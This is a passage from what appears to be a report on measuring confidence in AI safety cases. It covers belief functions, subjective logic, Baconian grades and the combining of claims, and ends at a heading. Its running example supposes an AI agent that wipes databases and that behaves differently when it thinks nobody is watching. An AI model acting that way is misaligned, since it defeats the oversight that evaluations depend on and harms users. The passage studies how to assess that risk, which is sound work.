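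A worked example gives a stronger reason to ask experts about ignorance. Two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, Dempster's rule gives 0.04 and Yager's 0.03. An analyst who has only the two percentages cannot tell which case applies. Lohn therefore advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. If the experts have studied the same evidence, neither rule applies, and Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging.

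The conversion to probability is a weak point. For the example model's tests, with "safe" in place of catastrophe, the triplet is [0.57, 0, 0.43], and the formula gives a probability of 1. The formula leaves out ignorance, so any evidence on one side, however weak, produces certainty when there is none on the other.

Different combination rules can give strange and varied results, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. Experts may also be worse at estimating belief and plausibility than probability because they have had less practice, or they may be better if a source's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of what it reports. Nobody can check which is true, because there is no record of catastrophes to compare the estimates with. The method's main purpose is to explain risk more clearly, not to measure it more accurately.

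### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, who criticised the theory in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In the version of his example that *DSmT* uses, two doctors examine a patient. The first gives 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumour, and the second gives 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the other 0.99 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.01 by 0.01, so belief in a tumour becomes 1, although both doctors thought it unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million.

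This result follows from what the doctors said, odd as it looks. The first gave concussion no chance and the second gave meningitis none, so a tumour is the only diagnosis that neither has ruled out. A Bayesian who multiplies their probabilities as independent evidence gets the same answer. If the assessor thinks each doctor has only a 0.9 chance of being reliable, the assessor assigns a tenth of the weight of each opinion to ignorance. Belief in a tumour then falls to 0.13, and belief in each of the other two diagnoses is 0.41.

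Rolf Haenni defended the rule along similar lines in 2005 by changing the model of the case. R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through this defence: the tumour has a plausibility of only 0.019, while meningitis and concussion both stay at 0.99. *DSmT* objects that Haenni's first solution lets the patient have more than one of the diseases, which Zadeh had excluded. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that the theory gives no way to tell beforehand when to trust the rule's result, and that discounting the sources does not always solve the problem.

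Others changed the rule. Yager's version gives the tumour 0.01 and ignorance 0.99. Philippe Smets, who developed his own version of the theory, left the conflict unassigned. According to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), he wanted to allow for the possibility that the true answer was not on the list. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) still treats such cases as a defect, and its own rule gives the two leading options about 0.5 each.

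Zadeh's case is a good reason to publish the conflict alongside the output of Dempster's rule. A reader told only that belief in a tumour is 1 cannot know that the rule discarded 99% of the combined mass. The conflict of 0.171 between the tests and the audit is much less alarming, but a reader should still see it.

### Provable and probable

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who pioneered Bayesian networks, raised deeper objections in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be very different from the probability that the claim is true. Someone deciding whether to replace a part in a circuit wants to know how likely the part is to be faulty, rather than how likely it is that the fault could be proved.

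In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a coin to guess which, and Paul will win $1,000 if the guess is right. Paul has a 50% chance whatever the sandwich is. But his belief in winning is 0, because neither heads nor tails would prove a win while the sandwich is unknown. If Mary reveals which sandwich she made, Paul's belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. People who acted on their beliefs alone would pay for this useless information.

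The gap between belief and plausibility can also close even though ignorance remains. One of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. The first asks a guard to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the guard names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the guard could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. Depending on that choice, the probability that the first prisoner is guilty is anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule nevertheless gives 1/2 for both belief and plausibility.

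Conditional evidence, which is common in safety arguments, is also a problem for belief functions. Suppose a claim B has support of 0.9 if an assumption A is true and 0.7 if A is false. B should then have support of at least 0.7. But people who use belief functions often represent "if A, then B" as "B or not A". With a mass of 0.9 on "B or not A" and 0.7 on "B or A", only the two together establish B, so belief in B is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Dividing the question into more cases makes this worse. With support of 0.9 in each of four cases, belief in B falls to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

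In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl reports that most of the theory's defenders agreed that belief and plausibility do not define a range of possible probabilities. Smets rejected any link with an underlying probability, but also called blind use of Dempster's rule "very dangerous indeed". Shafer argued that the rule does not apply to the prisoners puzzle, because it cannot combine several belief functions that depend on permanent relations between possibilities, rather than on relations that arise from a particular piece of testimony. Pearl asked for a precise test to distinguish the two kinds of relation.

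These objections are strong if belief is meant to guide bets, but weaker if it is meant to report what someone has shown. Pearl accepts that people sometimes want the probability of proof, for example when they ask years later whether a decision had been unavoidable. A regulator who asks how far a developer has established the full claim also wants the probability of proof, and 0.57 is a reasonable answer. But to estimate how many databases the model will wipe, the regulator needs the probability that the claim is true.

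### Turning belief into a decision

Smets used belief functions to weigh evidence and converted them to additive probability only when someone had to make a decision. His method, the pignistic transformation, divides the mass on each set equally among the set's members. From the tests alone, the full claim gets a probability of 0.57 + 0.43/2 = 0.785. After the audit, it gets 0.66 with Dempster's rule and 0.64 with Yager's. All three probabilities are far below the 0.98 at which release became worthwhile in the earlier example.

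Equal division brings back the principle of indifference, so the result depends on how the assessor lists the possibilities. If the assessor splits "unsafe" into "unsafe because of unfamiliar tools" and "unsafe for another reason", the 0.43 is divided equally among three possibilities instead of two. The probability of the full claim then drops from 0.785 to 0.71, although the evidence is the same. Smets's method also gives very different probabilities for the triplets in the CSET brief, about 0.25 for the sceptics and 0.50 for the concerned group, which reduces the 250-fold gap between them to a twofold one.

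Pearl prefers to convert belief functions into likelihood ratios. Evidence that supports a claim to degree *p* multiplies the odds in its favour by 1/(1 − *p*). The tests multiply the odds that the model is safe by 1/0.43, or 2.3, and the audit multiplies them by 0.7, for a combined factor of 1.63. A prior probability of 0.5 therefore rises to 0.62, and a prior of 0.1 rises to 0.15. This method keeps the prior separate from the evidence, but the decision-maker still has to choose a prior.

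### Subjective logic

Engineers calculating with belief functions often use subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book. In this system, an opinion about a claim consists of four numbers: belief *b*, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*. The first three add up to 1. The base rate is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. To make a decision, the assessor converts the opinion to a single probability, *b* + *au*.

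The assessor can calculate an opinion from *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations:

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*)

*d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + *W*)

*u* = *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*)

The prior weight *W* is usually 2 and plays the same role as *s* in Walley's model. Belief matches the lower end of Walley's range for the next run, and belief plus uncertainty matches the upper end. With *W* = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, an opinion corresponds to the beta posterior from a uniform prior.

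The example model's 3,000 clean runs give a belief of 3,000/3,002 = 0.9993 and an uncertainty of 2/3,002 = 0.0007. An assessor who attached this opinion to the full claim would make two mistakes. First, the opinion is about whether the next task will be clean, not whether the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, for which the uniform prior gave a probability of 95%.

A more serious problem is that the formulas use only the number of runs. Uncertainty would be 0.0007 whether those runs covered one kind of task, six or all ten, so it doesn't reflect the four untested conditions. The assessor must add that ignorance separately. If the chance that the tests represent deployment is 0.6, belief that the next task in deployment will be clean falls to 0.60 and uncertainty rises to 0.40. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the assessor's judgement about the tests.

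### Two uses in safety arguments

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to calculate confidence through a whole safety argument. The method assigns an opinion to each claim, each piece of evidence and each step from one to the next. It has separate operations for claims that must all be true, claims of which only one must be true, and independent evidence for the same claim. Herd and colleagues tried it on an invented argument with seven claims and three pieces of evidence. They assumed that, at each step, the conclusion has a belief of 0.95 if the premise is true and is certainly false if the premise is false.

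| Evidence | Belief in the top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Fully believed | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |

The last row shows that doubts about the steps can limit confidence even when the evidence is perfect. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence is often not independent, and that someone has to supply many opinions for a large argument. They also label one setting for an assumption in the argument "full uncertainty", but its disbelief is 1 and its uncertainty is 0, so it represents total disbelief.

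How an assessor arranges the argument can determine whether missing evidence affects the conclusion. In the invented argument, one of the seven claims had no evidence in any of the three cases. This did not weaken the claim above it, because the claim without evidence was only an additional source of support. If an assessor treated the example model's untested conditions the same way, the lack of evidence about them would not affect the conclusion.

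The assessor should instead require both the tested and the untested kinds of task to be safe. But subjective logic's operation for "and" can still be too generous, because it uses the base rates as well as the evidence:

*b* = *b*₁*b*₂ + [(1 − *a*₁)*a*₂*b*₁*u*₂ + *a*₁(1 − *a*₂)*u*₁*b*₂] / (1 − *a*₁*a*₂).

Suppose belief that the tested kinds are safe is 1, uncertainty about the untested kinds is 1, and both base rates are 0.5. Belief that both groups are safe is then 1/3, even though nothing supports the claim that the untested kinds are safe. Ordinary belief functions would give a belief of 0 that both groups are safe.

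Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply subjective logic to a vision system that detects traffic cones for a driving assistant. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann thought this uncertainty was too low because they did not know enough about the quality of the data, so they raised it by hand. The formulas would give the same belief whether the safety requirement was to find 90% of cones or 99%, although the results support the first and count heavily against the second.

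Their method then updates the opinion while the system is running. It examines ten video frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones in range. Frames without violations gradually raise belief and lower uncertainty. A violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. Herd and Heinemann made this penalty larger than Bayes's rule would impose because they wanted a prompt warning. In a driving simulator, belief fell when the detector missed cones and then slowly recovered. A short night-time sequence provided too few frames to remove the uncertainty. The method treats each group of ten frames as independent, but neighbouring groups may show the same cones in the same light, so uncertainty can shrink faster than it should.

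Monitoring the example model in use would provide evidence about the untested kinds of task, but this evidence would be easy to see only if those tasks were counted separately. Suppose the model performs 10,000 tasks in deployment and fails in 20 of the 1,000 that belong to the untested kinds, which is twice the failure rate the full claim allows. An opinion that pools these results with the original 3,000 runs has a disbelief of 0.0015, while a separate opinion about the untested kinds has a disbelief of 0.02.

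## Baconian grades: which reasons for doubt have been eliminated

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed grading a claim by how many reasons for doubt it has survived. Repeating the same test does not raise the grade. By a simple count, the example model scores six out of ten. Cohen also required the assessor to rank the doubts by importance, and the grade could then be as low as zero.

### The method of relevant variables

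Cohen named the grades after Francis Bacon, who in 1620 derided inductions that merely list favourable cases. Bacon thought a generalisation gains support by holding in many different circumstances, but he never worked out how to measure that support. In *Some Historical Remarks on the Baconian Conception of Probability*, Cohen calls ordinary mathematical probability "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal.

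*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) retells Cohen's main example, Karl von Frisch's work on bees. Von Frisch wanted to know whether bees can tell colours apart. He put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether the bees came back to it. But returning bees might be following the food source's shape or smell, so he varied those too. A thousand more trials with the same smell would not have shown that the bees were ignoring the smell.

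Cohen turned this into a general method:

1. Researchers in a field list the relevant variables, which are the kinds of circumstance that have falsified at least one generalisation of the same sort.
2. They put the variables in order, starting with the one most likely to falsify a new generalisation.
3. They design a series of tests. The first test varies the first variable, and each later test varies one more variable along with all the earlier ones.
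4. If a generalisation passes every test up to number *i* in a series of *n*, its grade is *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*".

Since each test includes the ones before it, a hypothesis that passes the fourth test has also passed the third. If a rival hypothesis in the same field passes only three tests, the evidence supports the rival less well.

Repeating a test can lower a grade by showing that an earlier pass was a mistake, but it cannot raise the grade, because it does not expose the hypothesis to a new kind of circumstance. Cohen applied this to statistical claims too. A larger sample gives more confidence in an estimate of a rate, while a higher grade requires the estimate to hold when the relevant variables change. The 95% for the narrow claim and a Baconian grade therefore measure different things, and an assessor can report both.

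The grades rank comparable hypotheses by support but don't measure how much more support one has than another, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. Only zero and the maximum have the same meaning in every field, and Cohen denied that people can compare intermediate grades across fields. The mating season probably matters more than temperature to a hypothesis about birds' plumage, and a patient's medical history may matter more than pregnancy to one about a drug's toxicity. Passing two tests in one field therefore has no fixed equivalent in the other.

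### Zero, denial and conjunction

Isaac Levi, whose credal sets appeared earlier, sets out Cohen's rules in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* (2008), a memoir for the British Academy. They differ from the additive rules in three ways:

| | Additive probability | Baconian grade |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The claim is certainly false | Nothing yet supports the claim |
| A claim and its denial | The two values sum to 1 | At most one is above zero |
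| Two claims together | The probability of one times the probability of the other given the first | The lower of the two grades |

These rules can easily express ignorance, since a claim and its denial can both have grade zero. Conflicting evidence is harder to express, because Cohen's rules do not allow both to have grades above zero. After the audit in the previous section, Dempster's rule gave the full claim a belief of 0.48 and its denial 0.16. Under Cohen's rules, the assessor would have to resolve that conflict before grading.

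The rule for conjunctions lets people accept claims one at a time without contradicting themselves. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is high enough for acceptance, someone can accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on, and conclude that no ticket will win, even though one must. Henry Kyburg, who devised this paradox, responded that people need not accept everything that follows from what they accept. Cohen answered that "ticket 1 will lose" has a Baconian grade of zero, because nobody has eliminated any reason to think it will win, so we should suspend judgement about each ticket. If several claims reach a Baconian threshold, everything that follows from them reaches it too.

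### Cohen's puzzles about legal proof

Cohen thought that courts already reason in this way. In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. If a civil claim needs only a probability above one half, the organisers can win against A. They can also win against every other spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees, even though both sides agree that 499 people have already paid.

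Cohen traces the problem to the additive rule for denials, which makes the two sides divide a fixed amount of merit. If each side must instead build its own case, the organisers lose because they have no evidence about A in particular.

Defenders of additive probability have several replies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* collects:

- Some would accept the verdict against A. Eyewitnesses are often unreliable too, and several American appeal courts have allowed convictions based on little more than a DNA match from a database search.
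- David Kaye and Dale Nance argue that a court should penalise the organisers if evidence that it would expect to see is missing. But at the rodeo the evidence is missing through no one's fault.
- A belongs to many groups besides the crowd at the rodeo, such as people with no history of trespassing, and another group might give another probability. The same problem affects every kind of evidence, though, including the word of a nervous witness.
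- Edward Cheng and others say that the seat count has no value as evidence because the organisers could have produced it whether or not A paid. Christian Dahlman disputes this.

The argument from missing evidence is more persuasive for AI models than for the rodeo, because a developer could usually have run the missing tests. Additive probability also isn't really the source of the odd verdicts. Ruling against all 1,000 people would wrong 499 of them, and ruling for all of them would let 501 off, so the first policy does make fewer mistakes. People reject it because they want more from a court than few mistakes.

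Cohen's other well-known puzzle concerns a plaintiff who must prove two independent claims. If each has a probability of 0.7, each passes the threshold of 0.5, but the probability that both are true is 0.49. Under Cohen's rule, the two claims together are as well supported as the weaker claim, so the plaintiff wins.

Cheng replies that a court should compare the plaintiff's story with each specific alternative. The probability that both claims are true is 0.49, which is higher than the probability that only the first is true (0.21), only the second is true (0.21), or neither is true (0.09). Rafal Urbaniak objects that "not both" is also an alternative, with a probability of 0.51. Philip Dawid prefers likelihood ratios, but according to Urbaniak these can also be lower for the pair than for either claim alone.

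The minimum rule becomes hard to defend when there are many claims. If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.7, the chance that all ten are true is about 3%. The grade can still be an accurate record that each claim has survived the same tests, but it would be a serious mistake to infer from it that all the claims are probably true together.

### Chains of testimony

David Schum, who studied evidence in law and intelligence work, extended Cohen's grades from single generalisations to chains of reasoning. The standard example is a witness who reports an event. In *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, Schum points out that what lawyers call direct evidence conceals several separate sources of doubt:

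- **Veracity:** does the witness believe what they said?
- **Objectivity:** does that belief follow from what the witness saw or heard?
- **Observational sensitivity:** did the witness see or hear correctly?

*Intelligence Analysis*, a textbook on reasoning from evidence, adds questions about a source's competence, such as whether the source could have observed the event.

Schum lists questions about each link in the chain and counts how many have favourable answers. Suppose two of three questions about veracity have favourable answers, as do one of two about objectivity and three of four about sensitivity. The first link, from the report to the witness's belief, then leaves one question open. The total rises to two by the second link and three by the third, so a longer chain gives weaker support, as one would expect.

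When an automated grader reports a clean run of the example model, the report can be doubted much like a witness's testimony. The report might not match the verdict the grader reached, the verdict might not follow from the log, and the log might leave out some of what the model did. All 3,000 clean runs depend on the same grader, so these doubts apply to each of them.

Schum insists that nobody can meaningfully add or divide Baconian grades, yet does arithmetic with them in the same works. An early version of the witness example even gives a formula that adds up the favourable answers at each link and divides by the total number of questions, with an extra point at each link for the benefit of the doubt. Graydon suggests reading the totals as an illustration and keeping a separate rank for each link. One witness is then at least as credible as another if they do at least as well on every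 link. A witness with ranks of 2, 1 and 3 is at least as credible as one with 2, 1 and 2, but cannot be ranked against one with 3, 1 and 2.

### Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted these ideas for safety cases. Their paper *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) sorts defeaters into three types by the part of an argument they attack. Its example is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. The last column of this table applies the same types to the argument that the example model meets the full claim because 3,000 test runs were clean.

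| Type of defeater | What it attacks | Harry | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his citizenship | Users' logs show failures above the limit |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was really born in London | The grader missed some failures |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Harry's parents were foreigners without settled status in Bermuda | The model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching |

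Only a rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. If Harry was born in London, he may still be British, but his supposed birth in Bermuda is no longer a reason to think so. The four untested kinds of task are undercutting defeaters because they are reasons why clean test results might not carry over to deployment, not signs that the model has failed.

*Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 paper by the same three researchers, draws the argument as a "confidence map", which shows each claim with the defeaters that threaten it. Its example is the claim that the keypad of a medical device has unambiguous markings. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. Each piece of evidence raises further doubts, such as whether the reviewers examined an old design or whether there were too few trials. The map ends with six defeaters, and the argument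 eliminates four of them, which gives a score of 4|6. The remaining two are that the people in the trials may have differed from the real users and that the conditions may have differed from real use.

Under Baconian grading, a successful test counts only if it eliminates a specific doubt, and once that doubt is gone, more of the same evidence adds nothing. If the doubt is that more than one failure might occur in 15,000 tests, then 15,000 tests without a failure remove it, and Goodenough and colleagues hold that 30,000 would not increase confidence. An assessor who wants credit for the extra tests must make a stricter claim, such as a lower failure rate.

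They also explain why they do not simply use the probability that a claim is true. Imagine a program with four blocks of code, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that shows up whenever the block runs. Before any testing, the probability that the program has no such error is already 0.999⁴, or 0.996. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this to 0.999. The Baconian score goes from 0|4 to 3|4, which better reflects what the test accomplished.

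As in the rodeo example, a general statistic largely determines the answer before anyone examines the particular case. But the 0.996 is useful if the 1 in 1,000 is well founded, because someone about to run the program cares more about the chance of an error than about how thorough the testers were. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people want to know how likely a system is to be safe. They would state the probability in the claim itself, for example "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and use the Baconian score to report how many doubts about that claim remain.

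### The example model's grade

With clean tests of six of the ten kinds of condition, the full claim has a simple count of 6|10.

Cohen's grade also depends on the order of the list. Suppose the assessors decide that the second most important doubt is whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. The evaluators have not tested this, so the model has passed only the first test in the series and its grade is 1. Passes further down the list do not count until the second test is done. Adding a million clean runs on the kinds already tested would not raise the grade either.

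| Ranks of the untested kinds | Simple count | Cohen's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 7th, 8th, 9th and 10th | 6 out of 10 | 6 |
| 2nd, 5th, 8th and 10th | 6 out of 10 | 1 |
| 5th, 8th and 10th, after a clean test of the 2nd | 7 out of 10 | 4 |
| 1st, 5th, 8th and 10th | 6 out of 10 | 0 |

These figures follow Graydon's account of Cohen. *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* counts a trial under ordinary conditions as the first grade, which would raise each figure by one.

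The table also shows which test to run next. A clean test of the second-ranked kind raises Cohen's grade from 1 to 4, while a clean test of the tenth-ranked kind does not raise it. Either test raises the simple count by one.

Someone must still decide when to count a doubt as eliminated. If the model failed in 1 of every 500 tasks of some tested kind, it would have a 37% chance of completing its 500 runs without a failure. A grade shows only whether the doubt was eliminated, so a reader cannot tell whether that took 500 runs or 50,000. Each pass therefore needs the number of runs next to it.

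Neither score distinguishes a test that the model failed from a test that nobody ran. If the model had wiped a database in every unwatched task, the simple count would still be 6|10 and Cohen's grade would still be 1. This is a surprising defect in a method meant to separate ignorance from disbelief. Goodenough and colleagues deal with it outside the score. When a doubt proves justified, the developer must fix the system or narrow the claim so that the failure no longer matters. For instance, the example model's developer could release it only for tasks that a person supervises.

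Cohen's tests are also more demanding than the example suggests. Every task in the example falls under exactly one kind, leaving no combinations to test. A real agent might do a very long task with unfamiliar tools in a setting that appears unmonitored. A cumulative test must vary these conditions together, and ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations.

### Graydon's objections to counting

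In a 2016 study for NASA, Patrick Graydon concluded that the simple count is not what Cohen meant by Baconian probability. In Graydon's view, Cohen and Schum could compare grades only because they fixed the order of the tests. Eliminative argumentation drops the order and counts every defeater equally.

But some defeaters matter more than others. In Graydon's example, a safety argument relies on a report of software tests. The testers may have used the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Eliminating either doubt adds a point to the score, although the second is barely worth mentioning. Graydon quotes a response from Goodenough and colleagues that a sensible developer would not list such trivial doubts, just as developers do not pad a safety case with extremely unlikely hazards. Graydon answers that two honest analysts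 can still divide the same doubts differently.

In the program with four blocks, for example, the single test follows one of two routes. From the same evidence, an analyst gets 3|4 by listing a doubt for each block, but 1|2 by listing a doubt for each route. Similarly, the example model's grade of 6|10 becomes 6|7 if the untested kinds are listed as a single doubt, or 1|5 if the tested kinds are combined instead.

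Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein themselves published the program example, as a warning against comparing scores. They answer that the remaining doubts are what matter, and *Eliminative Induction* calls the total number of doubts "not so interesting". A score of either 1|2 or 3|4 leaves one doubt, and someone has to decide whether it deserves more work.

This is a good answer for the program, but the number of remaining doubts can depend on the list too. The example model has four if the assessor names each untested kind and one if the assessor groups them together. A reader needs the names of the remaining doubts, because a doubt such as "Nobody has tested the model on tasks where it thinks nobody is watching" means the same thing however the assessor has divided the rest of the list.

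Calculating further with these scores makes the problem worse. Graydon describes a proposal by Lian Duan and colleagues to turn each score into a beta distribution, with the number of eliminated doubts as its first parameter and the number of remaining doubts as its second. The example model's score of 6|10 becomes Beta(6, 4). Duan and colleagues measure uncertainty by the distance between the curve's two inflection points, which is 0.37 here. If the assessor splits every doubt in two, the distribution becomes Beta(12, 8) and the distance falls to 0.24, so the assessor appears more certain without having learned anything.

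Graydon recommends renaming the count and telling readers that nobody has shown it to be valid. The count might still be useful, but researchers would have to show that its benefits outweigh the errors it causes, and Graydon knew of no study that had. Graydon prefers a 2011 proposal by Richard Hawkins and colleagues, which lists the doubts and explains why each is acceptable without giving a score. Graydon co-wrote that proposal, but the preference still follows from Graydon's argument.

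### Who writes and orders the list

Cohen expected each field to rank its variables by how often they had proved generalisations wrong. That is feasible for experiments on animals, which have a long record. Schum doubted that lawyers would ever agree on the most important question to ask a witness, and Graydon says it is unclear whether safety engineers always have an empirical basis for ranking their doubts. The record for frontier models is short, but it includes some relevant results, such as GPT-6 Astra's false labels, which appeared in one version of a prompt and not in another.

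According to Graydon, putting the variables in the best order mainly saves effort, because weak hypotheses then fail early. Valid comparisons require only that the order stay the same. But the developer of the example model could get any grade from 0 to 6 by rearranging the variables after seeing the results. An outside body could prevent this by fixing the order before testing begins.

The list of doubts can also be incomplete, so a score of 10|10 would mean only that the evidence had eliminated every doubt someone thought of. Goodenough and colleagues accept that no one can identify all the defeaters, and compare this to hazard analysis, where engineers work with the hazards they know about and add others as they discover them. Their keypad example includes a defeater for the possibility that the list of design errors is incomplete. This reminds readers of the problem, but it is hard to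 see what evidence could eliminate that doubt.

Scoring by doubts can also discourage people from looking for more of them. If a careful reviewer thinks of an eleventh condition that might make the example model fail, the score drops from 6|10 to 6|11, and Cohen's grade drops to 0 if the new condition belongs at the top of the list. This happens even though the model is no more dangerous than before and the assessment has improved. A developer who has to reach a certain score therefore has a reason not to look for new doubts. In *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, Grigorova and Maibaum see the main use of Baconian reasoning as making evaluators explore more conditions and recording how complete the evidence is, which was Keynes's concern. Rewarding reviewers for the doubts they find would serve that purpose better.

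### Decisions with grades

A developer cannot use a Baconian grade to work out whether the benefits of releasing a model outweigh the risk. In the earlier release decision, the developer needed a probability above 0.98. If the loss from failure had been 5 instead of 50, a probability above 0.83 would have been enough. The developer could not do this calculation with a grade of 1 or 6, because a grade cannot be multiplied by a gain or a loss.

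A regulator could use a threshold instead, and allow release only if the model has passed the first five tests on an agreed list. Cohen thought scientists and juries accept claims this way. The rule is easy to check, and a developer can't satisfy it by repeating an easy test. But the regulator has to choose the number five, and choose again for a more dangerous or more useful model, and the grades provide no basis for either choice.

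Grigorova and Maibaum suggest using Baconian reasoning to assess the coverage of the evidence and Bayesian calculation where there are enough data. For the example model, an assessor could report a 95% probability for the narrow claim and list the four untested kinds in order of importance. Anyone deciding about the whole deployment would still need to judge how likely the model is to fail on those kinds.

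### Ranking theory and possibility theory

Other theories share much of the structure of Cohen's grades but allow more calculation. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had used similar rules in the 1940s to measure how surprised an investor would be by an outcome. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory and the possibility theory of Didier Dubois and Henri Prade came later. *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* points out that, of these theories, only Cohen's draws its numbers from an ordered series of tests.

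In ranking theory, each possibility has a rank that shows how firmly a person disbelieves it, and at least one possibility must have rank 0. The rank of a claim is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. Suppose an assessor gives rank 0 to "the example model meets the limit", 2 to "it exceeds the limit because of unwatched tasks" and 5 to "it exceeds the limit for another reason". The claim that the model exceeds the limit then has rank 2, so the assessor believes with strength 2 that the model meets the limit. Someone with no opinion would give all three possibilities rank 0.

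Unlike Cohen's grades, these ranks can be added and subtracted, which gives a rule for updating them on new evidence. Suppose the assessor finds a log that seems to show destructive actions in unwatched tasks. The log would be unsurprising, with rank 0, if unwatched tasks were the problem, and would have rank 3 under either of the other possibilities. Adding these numbers to the old ranks of 0, 2 and 5 gives 3, 2 and 8. The assessor then subtracts the smallest, so that one possibility has rank 0 again, which leaves 1, 0 and 6. The assessor now believes that unwatched tasks push the model over the limit. But this result depends on the assessor's choice of 2 and 3, which are no easier to justify than a prior.

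Possibility theory uses a scale from 0 to 1. A claim is as possible as the most possible way in which it could be true, and it is certain to the degree that its denial is impossible. The belief function from the example model's tests has this form, with plausibility as possibility and belief as certainty. After the audit, both the claim and its denial had some support. Possibility theory cannot represent support for both, because it requires a claim or its denial to be fully possible, so the other must have a certainty of 0.

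## How confidence is combined across the argument of a safety case

A safety case contains many claims, and an assessor who has a confidence level for each still has to work out what they imply together. The simplest calculation lowers overall confidence with every claim added, so a careful case with dozens of claims can end up near zero. Belief functions, which need not be additive, give the same low figures. The result depends much more on how the claims are related to one another than on whether the confidence measure is additive.

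### Claims, side-claims and three layers of assessment

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases. The argument is a tree with the developer's main claim at the top. Each step breaks a claim into subclaims, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. A step usually has a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the subclaims to imply the claim above them.

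For the example model, the top claim is the full claim. One subclaim could be the narrow claim, and another could set the same limit for the untested kinds of task. The side-claim is that the ten kinds cover every task in deployment. Beneath the narrow claim, Bloomfield and Rushby would put the more modest claim that the evaluators observed no failures in 3,000 runs. They insist on separating the claim about what was measured from the useful claim because an argument can easily go wrong in moving from the first to the second.

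*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) assesses a safety case in three layers. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the subclaims and side-claim of each step imply the claim above, and that the evidence is strong enough to accept the lowest claims as true. Next they search for defeaters. They must refute each one, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk. They also consider the residual doubts together, since ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. They assign probabilities only after completing these two layers.

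The example model does not get past the first layer, because no evidence supports the subclaim about the untested kinds. To continue, the assessor must replace that subclaim with something they are willing to accept, such as the earlier assumption that the clean results carry over to the untested kinds. The assessor's confidence in that assumption was 0.6.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

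Suppose a claim follows if A and B are both true. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If A and B are independent, learning that A is true does not change the probability of B, so the right-hand side becomes P(A) × P(B). The assessor used this product rule to get 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 for the full claim.

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the ways the step could fail. At least one of A and B would have to be false. Adding their separate probabilities of being false counts any overlap twice, so the sum may be too large but is never too small:

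P(not A or not B) ≤ P(not A) + P(not B).

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

P(A and B) ≥ 1 − P(not A) − P(not B).

For the example model, the lower bound on P(A and B) is 1 − 0.05 − 0.4 = 0.55. This is a Fréchet bound, and it holds however A and B are related. The worst case occurs when A and B are never both false. The matching upper bound is the smaller of the two probabilities, here 0.60.

With only two claims, assuming independence hardly matters, because the combined confidence must lie between 0.55 and 0.60. With ten claims at 0.9 each, assuming independence gives a combined confidence of 0.35, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

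### A cyber-misuse safety case

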